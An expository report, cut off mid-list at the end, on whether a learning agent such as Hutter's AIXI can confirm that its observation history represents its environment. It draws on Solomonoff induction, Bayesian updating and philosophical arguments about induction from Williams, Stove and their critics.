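# Whether a learning agent can confirm that its observations represent its environment

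## The question, and the formal agent to which it is put

A learning agent is any system that forms expectations from what it has observed, such as an animal, a scientist, or a program that trades shares. Its observations are always a small part of what it tries to predict, so its success depends on whether they resemble the rest. Philosophers of induction and mathematicians who study learning have both investigated whether such an agent can establish, from its observations alone, that they fairly represent its environment.

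Suppose a robot was switched on in a mountain valley and has never left it. Its camera has recorded a thousand mornings, with grass and a river in every image and cloud in about half. The robot now has to predict tomorrow's sky, the ground beyond the ridge, and what would happen if it drove into the river. It can check whether the first five hundred mornings agree with the last five hundred, but even if they do, it can't compare the whole record with the world, because anything it observes becomes part of that record. A hiker with a map could tell whether the valley is ordinary. But if the hiker showed the robot the map, the robot would receive it as one more camera image and would have to interpret it in light of all the others.

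The robot should often go and look, as one reply suggests. But that gives it a longer record, now of two valleys, and the same question applies to both.

### Actions, percepts and histories

Replacing the robot with a formal agent helps show exactly what it can and cannot settle. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent and its environment taking turns in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent first emits an action (drive, turn or wait). The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (here the camera image) and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to make as large as possible. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history, and it is all the data the agent has.

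A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history, including histories that never occur. An environment is likewise a rule, or a probability distribution, that gives the next percept for every history and every action. The term is broader here than in ordinary use. The robot's environment includes the river and the ridge, but also the camera lens, the cable behind it and anything else between an action and the percept that follows. The environment also fixes what would have happened under other actions, such as what the camera would have shown if the robot had climbed in cycle 400 instead of waiting.

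Hutter assumes little about this rule. The environment's behaviour may change from year to year, and the latest image may not contain everything relevant to the next. The agent's situation is its entire history, so no situation occurs twice. Because the agent can never repeat what worked in an identical case, it has to generalise, which requires hypotheses.

### Weighing hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate environments and gives each one a positive weight, its prior probability. The list may be infinite so long as one can number its members, which is what "countable" means. To predict the next percept the agent averages the predictions of all the candidates, each in proportion to its weight. This weighted average is a Bayesian mixture. Writing $\nu_i$ for the candidate with number $i$ and $w(i)$ for its weight, the mixture $\xi$ is

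$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_i w(i)\, \nu_i(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

After each percept the weights change. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the rule for an agent that only predicts; with actions added, it reads

$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\; \nu_i(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{Z}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before cycle $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $e_t$ is the percept received. The divisor $Z$ is the sum of all the numerators, which is also the probability the mixture assigned to the percept. A candidate that assigned the percept probability 0.8 when the mixture assigned it 0.4 doubles in weight. A candidate that assigned it probability zero drops to zero weight and stays there. A candidate with zero prior weight also stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the prior weights must all be positive.

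The rule determines how the weights change but not their starting values. Sterkenburg uses the term "Bayesian establishment view" for the position that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating of this kind but does not constrain the prior. On that view, the prior expresses the agent's inductive assumptions, which nothing can justify in an absolute sense. If so, our robot's opinion about the far side of the ridge depends on the prior its designers chose. Ray Solomonoff made the most ambitious attempt to do better in 1964, when he proposed a single prior meant to suit every environment.

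### The universal mixture and AIXI

Solomonoff proposed putting every hypothesis that a computer program can express on the list, and favouring the short ones. Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, measures shortness. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal machine (a computer able to run any program). A string of a million ones has a low $K$ because a short program can generate it, while an irregular string of the same length has a high $K$ because the program has to specify each bit.

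A hypothesis whose shortest program has $K$ bits receives the prior weight $2^{-K}$, the chance that $K$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,024 and a 30-bit one at about 1 in a billion. $K$ depends somewhat on which machine runs the programs. The Bayesian mixture with these weights is called the universal mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Epicurus's advice to discard no hypothesis that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for simple ones. Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source.

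The universal mixture only predicts. Hutter's agent AIXI also acts. It chooses its action in cycle $k$ by the formula

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

which is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over programs $q$. $U$ is the universal machine, and a program counts only if, when the machine runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Those before cycle $k$ are the real history, so a program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes nothing. The rest are possible futures.
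- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of the program, $\ell(q)$ being its length in bits. The programs here are deterministic. Weighting probabilistic hypotheses by $2^{-K}$ gives the same mixture up to a constant factor.
- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward from now until cycle $m$, the horizon beyond which the agent does not plan.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the planning. AIXI averages over the percepts it might receive and picks the best action at each step, in order of time, so that later choices can depend on what it has seen by then.
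- $\arg\max$ means that the formula returns the action itself and not the reward it leads to.

AIXI is the best agent in a limited sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The report lists three core assumptions: the environment is computable, the prior is Solomonoff's, and somebody has specified a horizon or a way of discounting later rewards. None of these concerns the quality of the sample, and AIXI's formula has no term for whether the history is representative. AIXI takes the history as given and works from the programs that would have produced it.

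No one can build this agent, for a reason Sterkenburg shows with a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Then one could construct a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and writing down a digit to which it assigns a probability no higher than the other's. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never assigns a higher probability to the digit that comes next than to the alternative. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable itself. The same obstacle appears in the AIXI formula, where, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out, no general method can determine whether the universal machine will halt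 on a given input.

In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as computable asymptotically, which would mean that some procedure could produce successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter (2017) proved in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that the exact agent does not meet even this standard, although agents that come within any chosen margin of its performance do. Cruder approximations run on ordinary computers. Hutter's 2012 survey reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

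AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI. It therefore treats itself as outside its environment, exchanging messages with it. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings and point to a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues, in which the agent reasons about environments that include agents like itself.

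AIXI is impossible to build, but it is still useful for studying this question. If a real robot misjudges the world beyond the ridge, we can always suspect that it had too little memory, considered too few hypotheses, or stopped computing too soon. AIXI has none of these limits, so more computing power would not resolve anything its history leaves uncertain.

### Why shared percepts leave the odds alone

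A history can leave open which of two hypotheses is true. Under the Meadow hypothesis, the country beyond the ridge is much like the valley. Under the Salt hypothesis, a salt desert begins on the far side. The two make the same predictions about everything inside the valley. Suppose the robot initially considers Meadow nine times as probable as Salt.

Write the updating rule once for each hypothesis and divide the first line by the second. The divisor $Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

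$$\frac{w_{t+1}(\text{Meadow})}{w_{t+1}(\text{Salt})} = \frac{w_t(\text{Meadow})}{w_t(\text{Salt})} \times \frac{\nu_{\text{Meadow}}(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{\nu_{\text{Salt}}(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* explains that this is the number by which the ratio between two credences should be multiplied when the evidence comes in. If the percept is equally probable under Meadow and Salt, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

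If a thousand percepts arrive, each with probability one half under both hypotheses, then each hypothesis gives the whole history a probability of $2^{-1000}$. The weights are in the ratio $9 \times 2^{-1000}$ to $1 \times 2^{-1000}$, which is still 9 to 1. A million percepts of the same kind would also leave the ratio unchanged. But if a third hypothesis gives each of the thousand percepts a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.5, its weight relative to each of the other two falls by a factor of about 600 million. Bayesian updating is extremely sensitive to small differences between hypotheses, provided that those differences affect the probabilities assigned to the observed percepts.

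So two hypotheses that assign the same probability to the actual history keep their prior odds. Only the probability of the whole history matters, so the odds may shift when the hypotheses disagree at one step and return when a later disagreement offsets the first. If the two agree on every percept the agent will ever receive, their odds never change.

The robot's actions drop out of the comparison, as $Z$ does. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online guide to AIXI and its relatives, writes the probability of a full history as a product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each action and the probabilities that the environment gives to each percept. The policy is the same whichever hypothesis is true, so its factors cancel. The robot learns nothing about the desert merely from its decision to stay by the river. But that decision did determine which percepts it received, and therefore which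 disagreements between hypotheses those percepts could test. Meadow and Salt differ enormously about what happens to a robot that climbs the ridge, but the formula cannot compare them on this because the robot never climbed it.

The robot's confidence in Meadow can still rise. Suppose that Meadow starts at 9 per cent and Salt at 1 per cent, with the other 90 per cent spread over hypotheses that the thousand mornings of observations refute. Afterwards Meadow stands at 90 per cent and Salt at 10, so the robot has gone from thinking Meadow unlikely to being fairly sure of it. Its confidence rose because the observations eliminated the other hypotheses. They did not favour Meadow over Salt, since the robot already considered Meadow nine times as likely as Salt before the first observation.

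For AIXI the preference comes from program length. With weights of $2^{-K}$, if the shortest program for Meadow is 3 bits shorter than the one for Salt, the odds favor Meadow 8 to 1. If it is 20 bits shorter, they are about a million to one. The universal mixture contains many such pairs, because one can add to any program an instruction to behave differently after cycle 1,000. The instruction adds some bits, so the longer program starts with less weight, and its weight relative to the shorter one cannot rise before cycle 1,001.

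Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, treat something very close to this as a requirement rather than a defect. One of their four principles, time consistency, requires that an agent whose task stays the same not switch programs because of an observation that its chosen program already predicted. They argue that without this principle, the agent could later change its mind about what it had believed at the outset. This seems right, since an agent whose odds moved from 9 to 1 towards 20 to 1 merely because time had passed would be gaining confidence without evidence.

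Nothing in the process checks the starting odds. If they are badly wrong, an agent that never receives a percept that distinguishes between its hypotheses will keep acting on them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that this can happen to AIXI. Acting on a universal prior does not lead AIXI to explore enough, so it keeps the prior's bias indefinitely and can malfunction seriously if the prior is bad.

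### Four senses of "representative"

Whether the robot's history has been representative depends on what "representative" means. The word has at least four senses, which researchers study under different names, and no established term covers all of them. This report uses "sampling problem" for the question of what entitles an agent to treat its history as representative in any of these senses.

In the most familiar sense, the one pollsters use, a sample is representative if its proportions match those of a population. If 70 per cent of the stones in the robot's images are grey, the sample is representative when about 70 per cent of all stones are grey. Statisticians study this as sampling, and some philosophers have based a defence of induction on it. The population must be specified, because the same images may match the stones of the valley but not those of the continent.

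A sequence can also be representative in the sense that it is typical of its source, even when there is no population to compare it with. A thousand heads in a row is a possible result of tossing a fair coin a thousand times, but not a typical one, and an agent that saw it would draw the wrong conclusion even if it reasoned correctly. Theorems about learning usually set such cases aside. Sterkenburg, for example, requires a reliable predictor to succeed with probability 1 according to the true source, which allows it to fail on a set of sequences that the source has probability zero of producing. Typicality does not guarantee matching proportions. If a climate brings cloud on half of all mornings for three years and on every morning after that, the robot's first thousand mornings are typical of that climate but a poor guide to the fourth year.

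Coverage is a separate question of whether the data include what other actions would have revealed. A robot that has waited by the river every morning may have a typical record of what happens when it waits, with all the proportions right, but no data about driving into the water. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, study this problem as exploration and off-policy learning. Game theorists address it when they study players whose mistaken beliefs are never tested. An agent cannot solve the problem by trying everything. The agent Hutter has in mind exchanges messages of around $2^{16}$ bits with its environment over a lifetime of perhaps $2^{32}$ cycles, while the number of possible exchanges in a single cycle is around $2^{65536}$.

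Finally, something may have filtered or altered the data before they arrived. The lens may have a grey tint, or the robot's software may delete dark images to save space. A flood that swept the robot away would have taken its images too, so no surviving record shows one. Writers call these problems selection effects, survivorship bias or sensor tampering, depending on the cause. Random noise is a lesser worry because much of it averages out over a thousand images, while a tint does not.

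In AIXI's formalism, the environment includes the lens, so "a grey valley" and "a green valley behind a grey lens" are two programs. They output the same percepts, so they keep their prior odds. Which one is true makes no difference to predicting the next image, but it matters to anyone who wants to know the colour of the grass or expects a hiker to wipe the lens some day.

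## Are most samples representative? The statistical argument for induction

The robot in the valley expects tomorrow's sky to resemble the skies it has recorded. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning could support such an expectation, and he concluded that none could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved resemble the observed. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in geometry, can't establish that assumption, because it proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and nature could change its course without contradiction. For example, the next loaf of bread could poison a man whom every earlier loaf has nourished. Reasoning from experience can't establish the assumption either, because the argument that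 unobserved cases will resemble observed ones since they have done so until now already relies on it.

Hume didn't expect people to stop making predictions. He thought that habit would keep them at it whatever philosophers concluded.

Hume's dilemma rules out a mathematical proof that the next loaf will nourish, but it doesn't obviously rule out a proof that it *probably* will. Donald Cary Williams tried to give such a proof in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove followed him in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). They argued that nearly all large samples are representative in the pollster's sense, meaning that they have about the same proportions as the population they come from, so our sample probably is too. If that is right, the robot can trust its thousand mornings of observations without ever seeing a map.

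### Counting subsets

Suppose a barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red, and somebody is about to take one out. With no other information, it is reasonable to be 99 per cent confident that the ball will be red. Philosophers call this step the statistical syllogism, or direct inference, and few dispute it. It runs from a population to one of its members, whereas induction runs from a sample to a population. Williams's trick was to treat the entire sample as a single ball from a much bigger barrel, one that contains every possible sample of the same size. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument, which goes roughly like this:

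1. If most Fs are G, and all one knows about some item is that it is an F, then it is probably G.
2. Most large subsets of a finite population match it, meaning that they have roughly the same proportions.
3. Our sample is a large subset of the population.
4. So our sample probably matches the population.
5. If the sample matches the population, the population matches the sample. So if 95 per cent of the ravens in our sample are black, probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are.

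Step 2 is mathematics, and it goes back to a theorem that Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713. Campbell and Franklin's example is a barrel of 100,000 balls, one third blue, one third yellow and one third black, from which someone takes 1,000. If a barrel of $N$ balls contains $B$ blue ones, the fraction of all subsets of size $n$ that contain exactly $k$ blue balls is

$$\frac{\binom{B}{k}\binom{N-B}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

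where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ things from $N$. Put in 100,000 for $N$, 33,333 for $B$ and 1,000 for $n$, add up the fractions from $k = 304$ to $k = 363$, and the total is about 0.96. So in about 96 per cent of the possible samples, the share of blue is within three percentage points of its share in the barrel. If yellow and black must also fall within three points, the figure drops to roughly nine in ten.

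The size of the barrel hardly matters, since the figure for blue is still about 96 per cent with a hundred million balls in the same proportions. Sample size does matter a good deal. In *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, Millican (1996) gives the example of samples of 10,000, at least 95 per cent of which match the population to within one percentage point.

The count requires only that the population is finite and that each ball either is or isn't blue. It doesn't depend on the proportion of blue balls, how anyone packed the barrel, or who draws the sample. This generality makes the argument attractive but also leads to a problem, because the count is a fact about a list of subsets and would be true even if nobody ever drew a sample. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a later paper that borrows the argument for a narrower purpose, distinguishes the count from the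 sampling method, noting that a biased method might never yield a representative sample even though nearly all subsets are representative.

Suppose the balls came in 100 bags of 1,000, each bag all blue, all yellow or all black, and that whoever draws the sample always takes one whole bag. None of these 100 samples is representative. But there are so many other subsets of 1,000 balls that these 100 make no visible difference to the share that are representative, which is still 96 per cent.

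### Whether the draw has to be fair

Campbell and Franklin quote four reviewers of the two books who objected at this point. Alice Ambrose wrote in 1948 that one would need some assurance that every sample was equally likely to be drawn. Frederick Will, in the same year, saw no reason why the most common kind of possible sample should also be the most common kind of actual sample. M. B. Brown, reviewing Stove in 1987, added that any evidence that our sampling is fair would itself be inductive, which brings back Hume's problem of induction.

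Marcus Giaquinto gave the best example, also in 1987. In his example, a high proportion of ravens are not black, but these birds live in very remote regions, are hard to spot, and look like another species to the people who do spot them. A large sample of ravens will then probably contain too high a proportion of black ones, even though most large subsets of ravens don't.

Campbell and Franklin argue that a person can rationally expect a sample to match its population without a positive reason to believe the sampling was fair, as long as they have no reason to suspect bias. Suppose someone takes 1,000 balls from the top of the barrel. If a reliable informant who has just looked inside reports that the top layer is mostly blue, the person should expect a mostly blue sample. Without the report, they should expect the sample to match the barrel, because matching samples far outnumber the rest.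 It would be strange to expect an all-yellow sample for no reason.

They also think the critics are asking for something incoherent. If an "unbiased" sample is one that matches the population, we can't know that a sample is unbiased without already knowing what the population is like, and then there is nothing left to infer. Williams called this demand "extortionate and self-contradictory".

Campbell and Franklin argue that nobody needs a method that would pick every possible sample equally often in the long run, though this may be all the critics want. Suppose a method always takes ball number 85 from the barrel of 99 red balls and one other. Someone with no information about that ball should still expect it to be red, even though the method never picks any other. The critics also cannot reasonably want a guarantee that observation will match the population in the end, because the unobserved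 remainder might always be different.

Finally, Campbell and Franklin argue that someone who insists on randomisation has to reason that this is a large sample from a randomised method, that most such samples match the population, and that this one therefore probably does too. Williams's argument is the same except that it doesn't mention a randomised method, and they don't see how anyone could accept the first argument and reject his.

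But "samples" means different things in the two versions. In the longer one it means samples that a method produces, and in the shorter one it means subsets on a list, almost none of which anyone will ever draw. A critic can grant that both inferences are reasonable for someone who knows nothing more, but object that we nearly always do know more, for instance that our sample is a single bag.

### The orange birds and the trained dog

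Two of Campbell and Franklin's own cases test their reply. In one, a person observes 1,000 birds of a new type, all orange, and then learns that they came from a valley where every bird is orange, whatever colour such birds are elsewhere. This gives the person reason to think the sample unrepresentative, so they should lose confidence. That seems right, but the news changed nothing about the 1,000 birds. A robot that lives in the valley gets no such news, so by the same rule it may go on believing that birds everywhere are orange. The rule therefore lets an agent generalise more confidently from one place when it knows less about how birds vary from place to place.

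Campbell and Franklin would probably accept this. They hold that probability is always relative to one's premises, and that the "odds" they speak of concern what it is reasonable to believe, not how often anything happens. This is a coherent account of reasonable belief under ignorance, but it gives the robot no assurance that beliefs formed this way usually turn out true.

In the other case, a dog fetches the ball. If we know that somebody has trained the dog to avoid red balls, we should not expect a red one. If such training is merely possible, Campbell and Franklin tell us to ignore it, partly because the dog might equally well have learned to avoid yellow, blue or some other colour.

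These possibilities don't cancel, though. A dog that avoids red lowers the chance of a red ball from 99 per cent to zero, while a dog that avoids another colour can raise it only from 99 to 100. So the possibility of red-avoidance always lowers our confidence that the ball will be red, by an amount that depends on how probable we think red-avoidance is. The effect is tiny if we put that probability at one in a thousand, but our confidence halves if we put it at one in two. Campbell and Franklin can still say that a reason for suspicion must be more than negligible, and that dogs trained to avoid red balls are very rare. That is true, but we know such dogs are rare from our experience of dogs.

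Their answer to Giaquinto is similar. Someone who looks for ravens in valleys and on plains would notice white ravens if any were there, so missing the ones in the mountains is just bad luck. This answers only part of what Giaquinto asked. In his case, people also mistake the odd-coloured birds for something else when they see them. "Unlucky" is not a good description of a method that fails in this way, because it will keep failing.

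Campbell and Franklin have a better answer to the complaint that samples usually come from one place or one time. Bipin Indurkhya argued in 1990 that nobody should draw conclusions about all the world's ravens from Australian ones. Campbell and Franklin reply that only experience can show whether such samples mislead, and that it has shown that some do and some don't. Swans vary in colour from place to place, and voters vary in opinion from suburb to suburb, but fire burns and snow is white wherever people have looked. Agricultural researchers randomise which plots get which seed because they have found that fertility varies across a field, but they don't randomise the colour of the seed packets because nobody has reason to think it affects growth.

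This is a convincing account of how scientists decide what to randomise. It also shows how much they rely on earlier and wider samples, which somebody also had to trust. A robot that has observed only one valley cannot use a wider sample to learn which differences matter.

### Green, grue and the choice of properties

The count has another weakness, regardless of who draws the sample. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined drawing a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, the last of them VE Day, and getting a red one every time. He then defined a property S, which a marble has if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are both red and S, so the record equally supports expecting the next one to be red and expecting it to be S, but a marble drawn after VE Day cannot be both. Goodman's better-known version uses emeralds and the word "grue",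 which applies to things observed before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

*A brief response to Dr Eugene Earnshaw* (2017), a blog post about a recent revival of Williams's argument, raises this objection to the counting of samples. Suppose people have examined 1,000 of 10,000 emeralds before the critical time and found them all green. All 1,000 are then also grue. Most subsets of 1,000 emeralds match the population in their share of green things, and most also match it in their share of grue things. By Williams's reasoning, nearly all emeralds are probably green and nearly all are probably grue.

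They can't be both, because a grue emerald among the remaining 9,000 is a blue one. If the 9,000 are green, only a tenth of all emeralds are grue, although the entire sample is. If they are blue, the same is true of green. So whatever colour the other emeralds are, the sample is unrepresentative in its share of green, its share of grue, or both, although the count makes either mismatch look extremely improbable.

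Even if grue is abnormal because its definition mentions when people made their observations, the argument still needs a rule that admits green and excludes grue. Counting subsets can't supply one, because it treats every way of dividing a population in two alike. Williams wrote in 1953 that he had found "neither the patience nor the capacity" to work out the law governing such predicates. Stove excluded them, and *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* notes that he never explained why. That paper avoids the difficulty by assuming that the scientists in its example already know which categories are fit for induction. The assumption is reasonable for a physicist with a laboratory but doesn't help someone who is trying to answer Hume.

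Goodman's device works with place as well as time. The Salt hypothesis, with its desert beyond the ridge, has just this form.

Even ordinary properties cause trouble. Ernest Nagel pointed out in his 1947 review that a man of 65 has lived through about 24,000 rotations of the Earth. If Williams were right, someone with no other evidence could conclude that the man would very probably be alive for every future rotation. A defender can reply that we do have other evidence about old men, and that a reasoner who had never heard of death might reasonably expect him to go on living. But Nagel's example involves a property that can't be regained once lost, so the days on which a man is alive all come before the days on which he isn't. Counting subsets doesn't take that order into account.

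### Before and after looking at the sample

Patrick Maher's 1996 criticism would apply even if the sample were drawn perfectly fairly. Ian Hacking had made a similar point about Bernoulli's theorem in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, "high probability" may mean that a procedure is usually right or that a particular conclusion is credible on a particular occasion. Counting representative samples supports only the claim about the procedure. To know how credible it is that a particular population resembles the sample drawn from it, one has to use Bayes' rule, which requires prior probabilities.

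Suppose there are 100,000 ravens, and an agent gives equal prior probability to every way of colouring them individually black or white, as if a coin toss had decided each bird's colour. Nearly all of these colourings make about half of the ravens black, and nearly all samples of 1,000 are about half black too. Before looking, the agent can therefore be about 95 per cent sure that its sample will match the population to within three percentage points. Now suppose all 1,000 birds in the sample are black. On this prior, the colours of the sampled birds carry no information about the others, so the agent still expects about half of the remaining 99,000 to be black. It is now practically certain that its sample does not match the population, even though the draw was fair and most possible samples of that size still do.

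Schwarz's *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction* gives a smaller version of this example. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to every possible sequence of colours for 101 ravens. After seeing 100 black ones, it will think the last is as likely to be white as black. Schwarz remarks that such a prior doesn't seem obviously crazy. Williamson's *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022) reports that Rudolf Carnap, who spent years trying to construct a logic of induction, saw that equal weights of this kind prevent all learning from experience and chose other priors instead.

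One alternative, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to spread the weight evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens instead of over the sequences. After 100 black ravens, the probability that the next is black is then 101/102, or about 0.99. Both priors give every possibility equal weight, but they differ in what counts as a possibility, and only the prior over proportions supports induction.

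Millican thinks critics are wrong to look for a hidden reversal in the argument's last step. If the sample is within a percentage point of the population, then the population is within a percentage point of the sample, so the step is only arithmetic. He places the fault earlier, in the inference that our sample probably matches the population because most samples do. He is right about the arithmetic, but Maher questions whether the probability of a match is still 95 per cent once we have seen the sample. If it isn't, the last step can't restore it.

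### Where equal chances might come from

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives the most careful account of what an agent would have to know for the argument to work. It starts from an urn that holds 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. Someone about to draw knows this, and also knows that the draw will come from the black ball's compartment. Although 99.9 per cent of the balls are white, it would be absurd for this person to expect a white one. The argument therefore needs a further condition, and the paper proves that this one is enough: for the person drawing, any given white ball is as likely to come out as any given black ball. If the urn holds $n$ balls, their equal chances add up to 1, so each ball has a chance of $1/n$. If $m$ of the balls are white, the chance of drawing a white one is $m/n$. Applied to samples, the condition is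 that the agent's sample is as likely to be any given representative sample as any given unrepresentative one.

This can hold even when the sample isn't chosen at random. Suppose a tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and somebody draws a number from a hat and paints the ball in that position black. A person who always takes the front ball has a 99 per cent chance of getting a white one, because the position of the black ball is random.

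The tube example helps with an objection about time. Millican, building on a point Nelson made in 1948, observes that all our samples come from the past, while our predictions mostly concern the future. The objection is that a count over a whole population no longer describes our situation once we divide the population in two and draw from only one part. In the paper's own example, a succession of observers will watch for sunrises on the first 250,000 of 500,000 days, starting tomorrow. They can't sample the later half, but the person with the tube can't choose a ball from the back either, and that restriction does no harm there.

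So the objection isn't fatal, but the tube only replaces an assumption about the hand with one about the tube. The observers need a reason to believe that the misleading stretches are not at the front, and that is very close to what Hume was asking for. The paper shows only that this assumption is consistent with the example, and does not argue that it is true.

One might try to derive equal chances from ignorance alone, using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The paper applies it to a philosophy professor who collects 250,000 of the more than a million birds on the planet Yog. She has no more reason to think that she has collected any particular representative sample than any particular unrepresentative one, so she treats them as equally probable and concludes that hers is representative with a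 probability of at least 0.99.

She then imagines an omnipotent demon that has made sure her sample misleads her. She has no evidence for or against the demon, so the principle of indifference gives each possibility a probability of one half. The probability that her sample is representative is then at most one half. Her earlier figure of 0.99 is incompatible with any probability above 0.01 for the demon. She could lower the demon's probability by inventing a hundred stories in which some spirit makes her sample representative, but that would be cheating. Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as a bare possibility. Most people would agree, but dismissing it means giving it a very low prior, which neither the count of samples nor the principle of indifference supplies. The paper does not claim to have refuted Stove, but it expresses doubt that this version of his argument can succeed.

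### Whether the argument carries over to an agent's history

Even if Williams was right about barrels, it is not clear that his argument applies to a history like the robot's. One obstacle is that the count requires a population of items that share properties, whereas in Hutter's formalism no situation occurs twice. Grouping percepts, say into cloudy mornings and clear ones, would create a population, but somebody has to choose the groups, and that choice raises Goodman's problem again.

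Observations also come in an order, which proportions ignore. Millican reports an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a coin-tossing machine repeatedly alternates between 0 and 1. After the latest 1, anyone would expect a 0, although the proportions alone would give even odds. Millican adds a machine that produces a long run of zeros and then a run of ones, where the natural conclusion is that something has changed. An agent that disregards order treats its data as exchangeable, which means that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many outcomes of each kind it contains. Williamson, citing the philosopher Donald Gillies, notes that this is usually appropriate only for outcomes one believes to be independent. The robot has no grounds for believing that about its mornings, since weather tends to persist.

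Campbell and Franklin restrict the count to finite populations. This works for ravens, but an agent's future may have no set end, and any finite beginning of an infinite sequence is compatible with any long-run proportion. Imposing a last cycle, as Hutter's horizon does, makes the population finite again, but the agent's history is still always the first part of that population, and the agent can never draw a different sample.

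The agent's own choices create a harder problem. Always taking ball number 85 was harmless because the number had nothing to do with the colour. But a robot that acts for reward goes where it expects to find reward, so its expectations affect what it observes. It is like a dog that has learned to fetch balls of one colour, except that the robot knows its sampling is selective. By Campbell and Franklin's rule, it therefore has a reason to suspect its sample.

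Finally, Indurkhya described a sealed room containing a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, takes it back, and passes out another. Over 3,000 rounds, 95 per cent of the balls passed out are black. Indurkhya would not generalise from this to the room, since the person might be using the same two balls over and over, and he thought the same would hold if a machine passed the balls. Campbell and Franklin answer that the set-up is suspicious, and that some of the suspicion about the person carries over to the machine. But Hutter's agent receives all its percepts the way the observer outside the room receives the balls. It has never experienced an innocent arrangement to compare with this one, so it can't tell whether to be suspicious.

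Anyone who treats a history as one of many equally likely subsets must therefore justify that assumption separately. Solomonoff's predictor forecasts the colour of the next raven without this assumption, by weighing programs that generate the entire sequence in order.

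## How universal induction avoids a sampling assumption

Williams reasoned from a sample to a population, and his critics asked why the sample should be expected to match the population. In Solomonoff's theory, the agent predicts how a sequence of percepts will continue, and no population is involved. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem can take this form. "Are ravens black?" becomes "Will the next raven be black?", and a classification problem becomes a sequence of examples and labels in which the next label has to be predicted.

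Suppose for now that someone has bolted our robot to a rock, so that it watches and predicts but can't choose where to look.

### From populations to streams

A hypothesis in this theory is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the probability of each possible next percept. Rathmanner and Hutter's examples are a fair coin, which gives heads a probability of one half whatever came before, and a deck of cards in a fixed order, which gives the next card a probability of 1. The mathematics doesn't need a mechanism behind the percepts, though people usually picture one. "Hypothesis", "model" and "environment" therefore all mean the same thing, a probability distribution over streams of percepts. Hutter (2007) writes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that they "are the same objects".

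The environment here is whatever produces the robot's observations, including its camera, so a bias in how data reach the robot is part of the environment. Giaquinto's elusive non-black ravens would bias a survey of ravens, but a predictor can learn and use the regularity that nearly all the birds recorded as ravens will be black. Similarly, if the person in Indurkhya's sealed room passes out the same two balls over and over, a short program can describe what the observer receives without describing the other 999,998 balls.

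The agent's history is the beginning of a sequence the environment produced, so the question of whether it is a fair sample of the environment hardly arises. The history can mislead the agent only by chance, as when a fair coin starts with a long run of heads.

### Independence, stationarity and ergodicity

Statisticians usually connect past and future data by making assumptions about the source. Three are common.

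- Percepts are independent if the probability of each one doesn't depend on the others. If the probabilities are also the same at every step, the data are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., like draws from an urn when somebody puts the ball back each time. Weather isn't like this, because one cloudy morning makes another more likely.
- A source is stationary if the probability of any pattern, such as three cloudy mornings in a row, is the same whenever one starts looking. This allows weather to persist but rules out a changing climate.
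- A source is ergodic if averages along one long record settle on the source's own probabilities.

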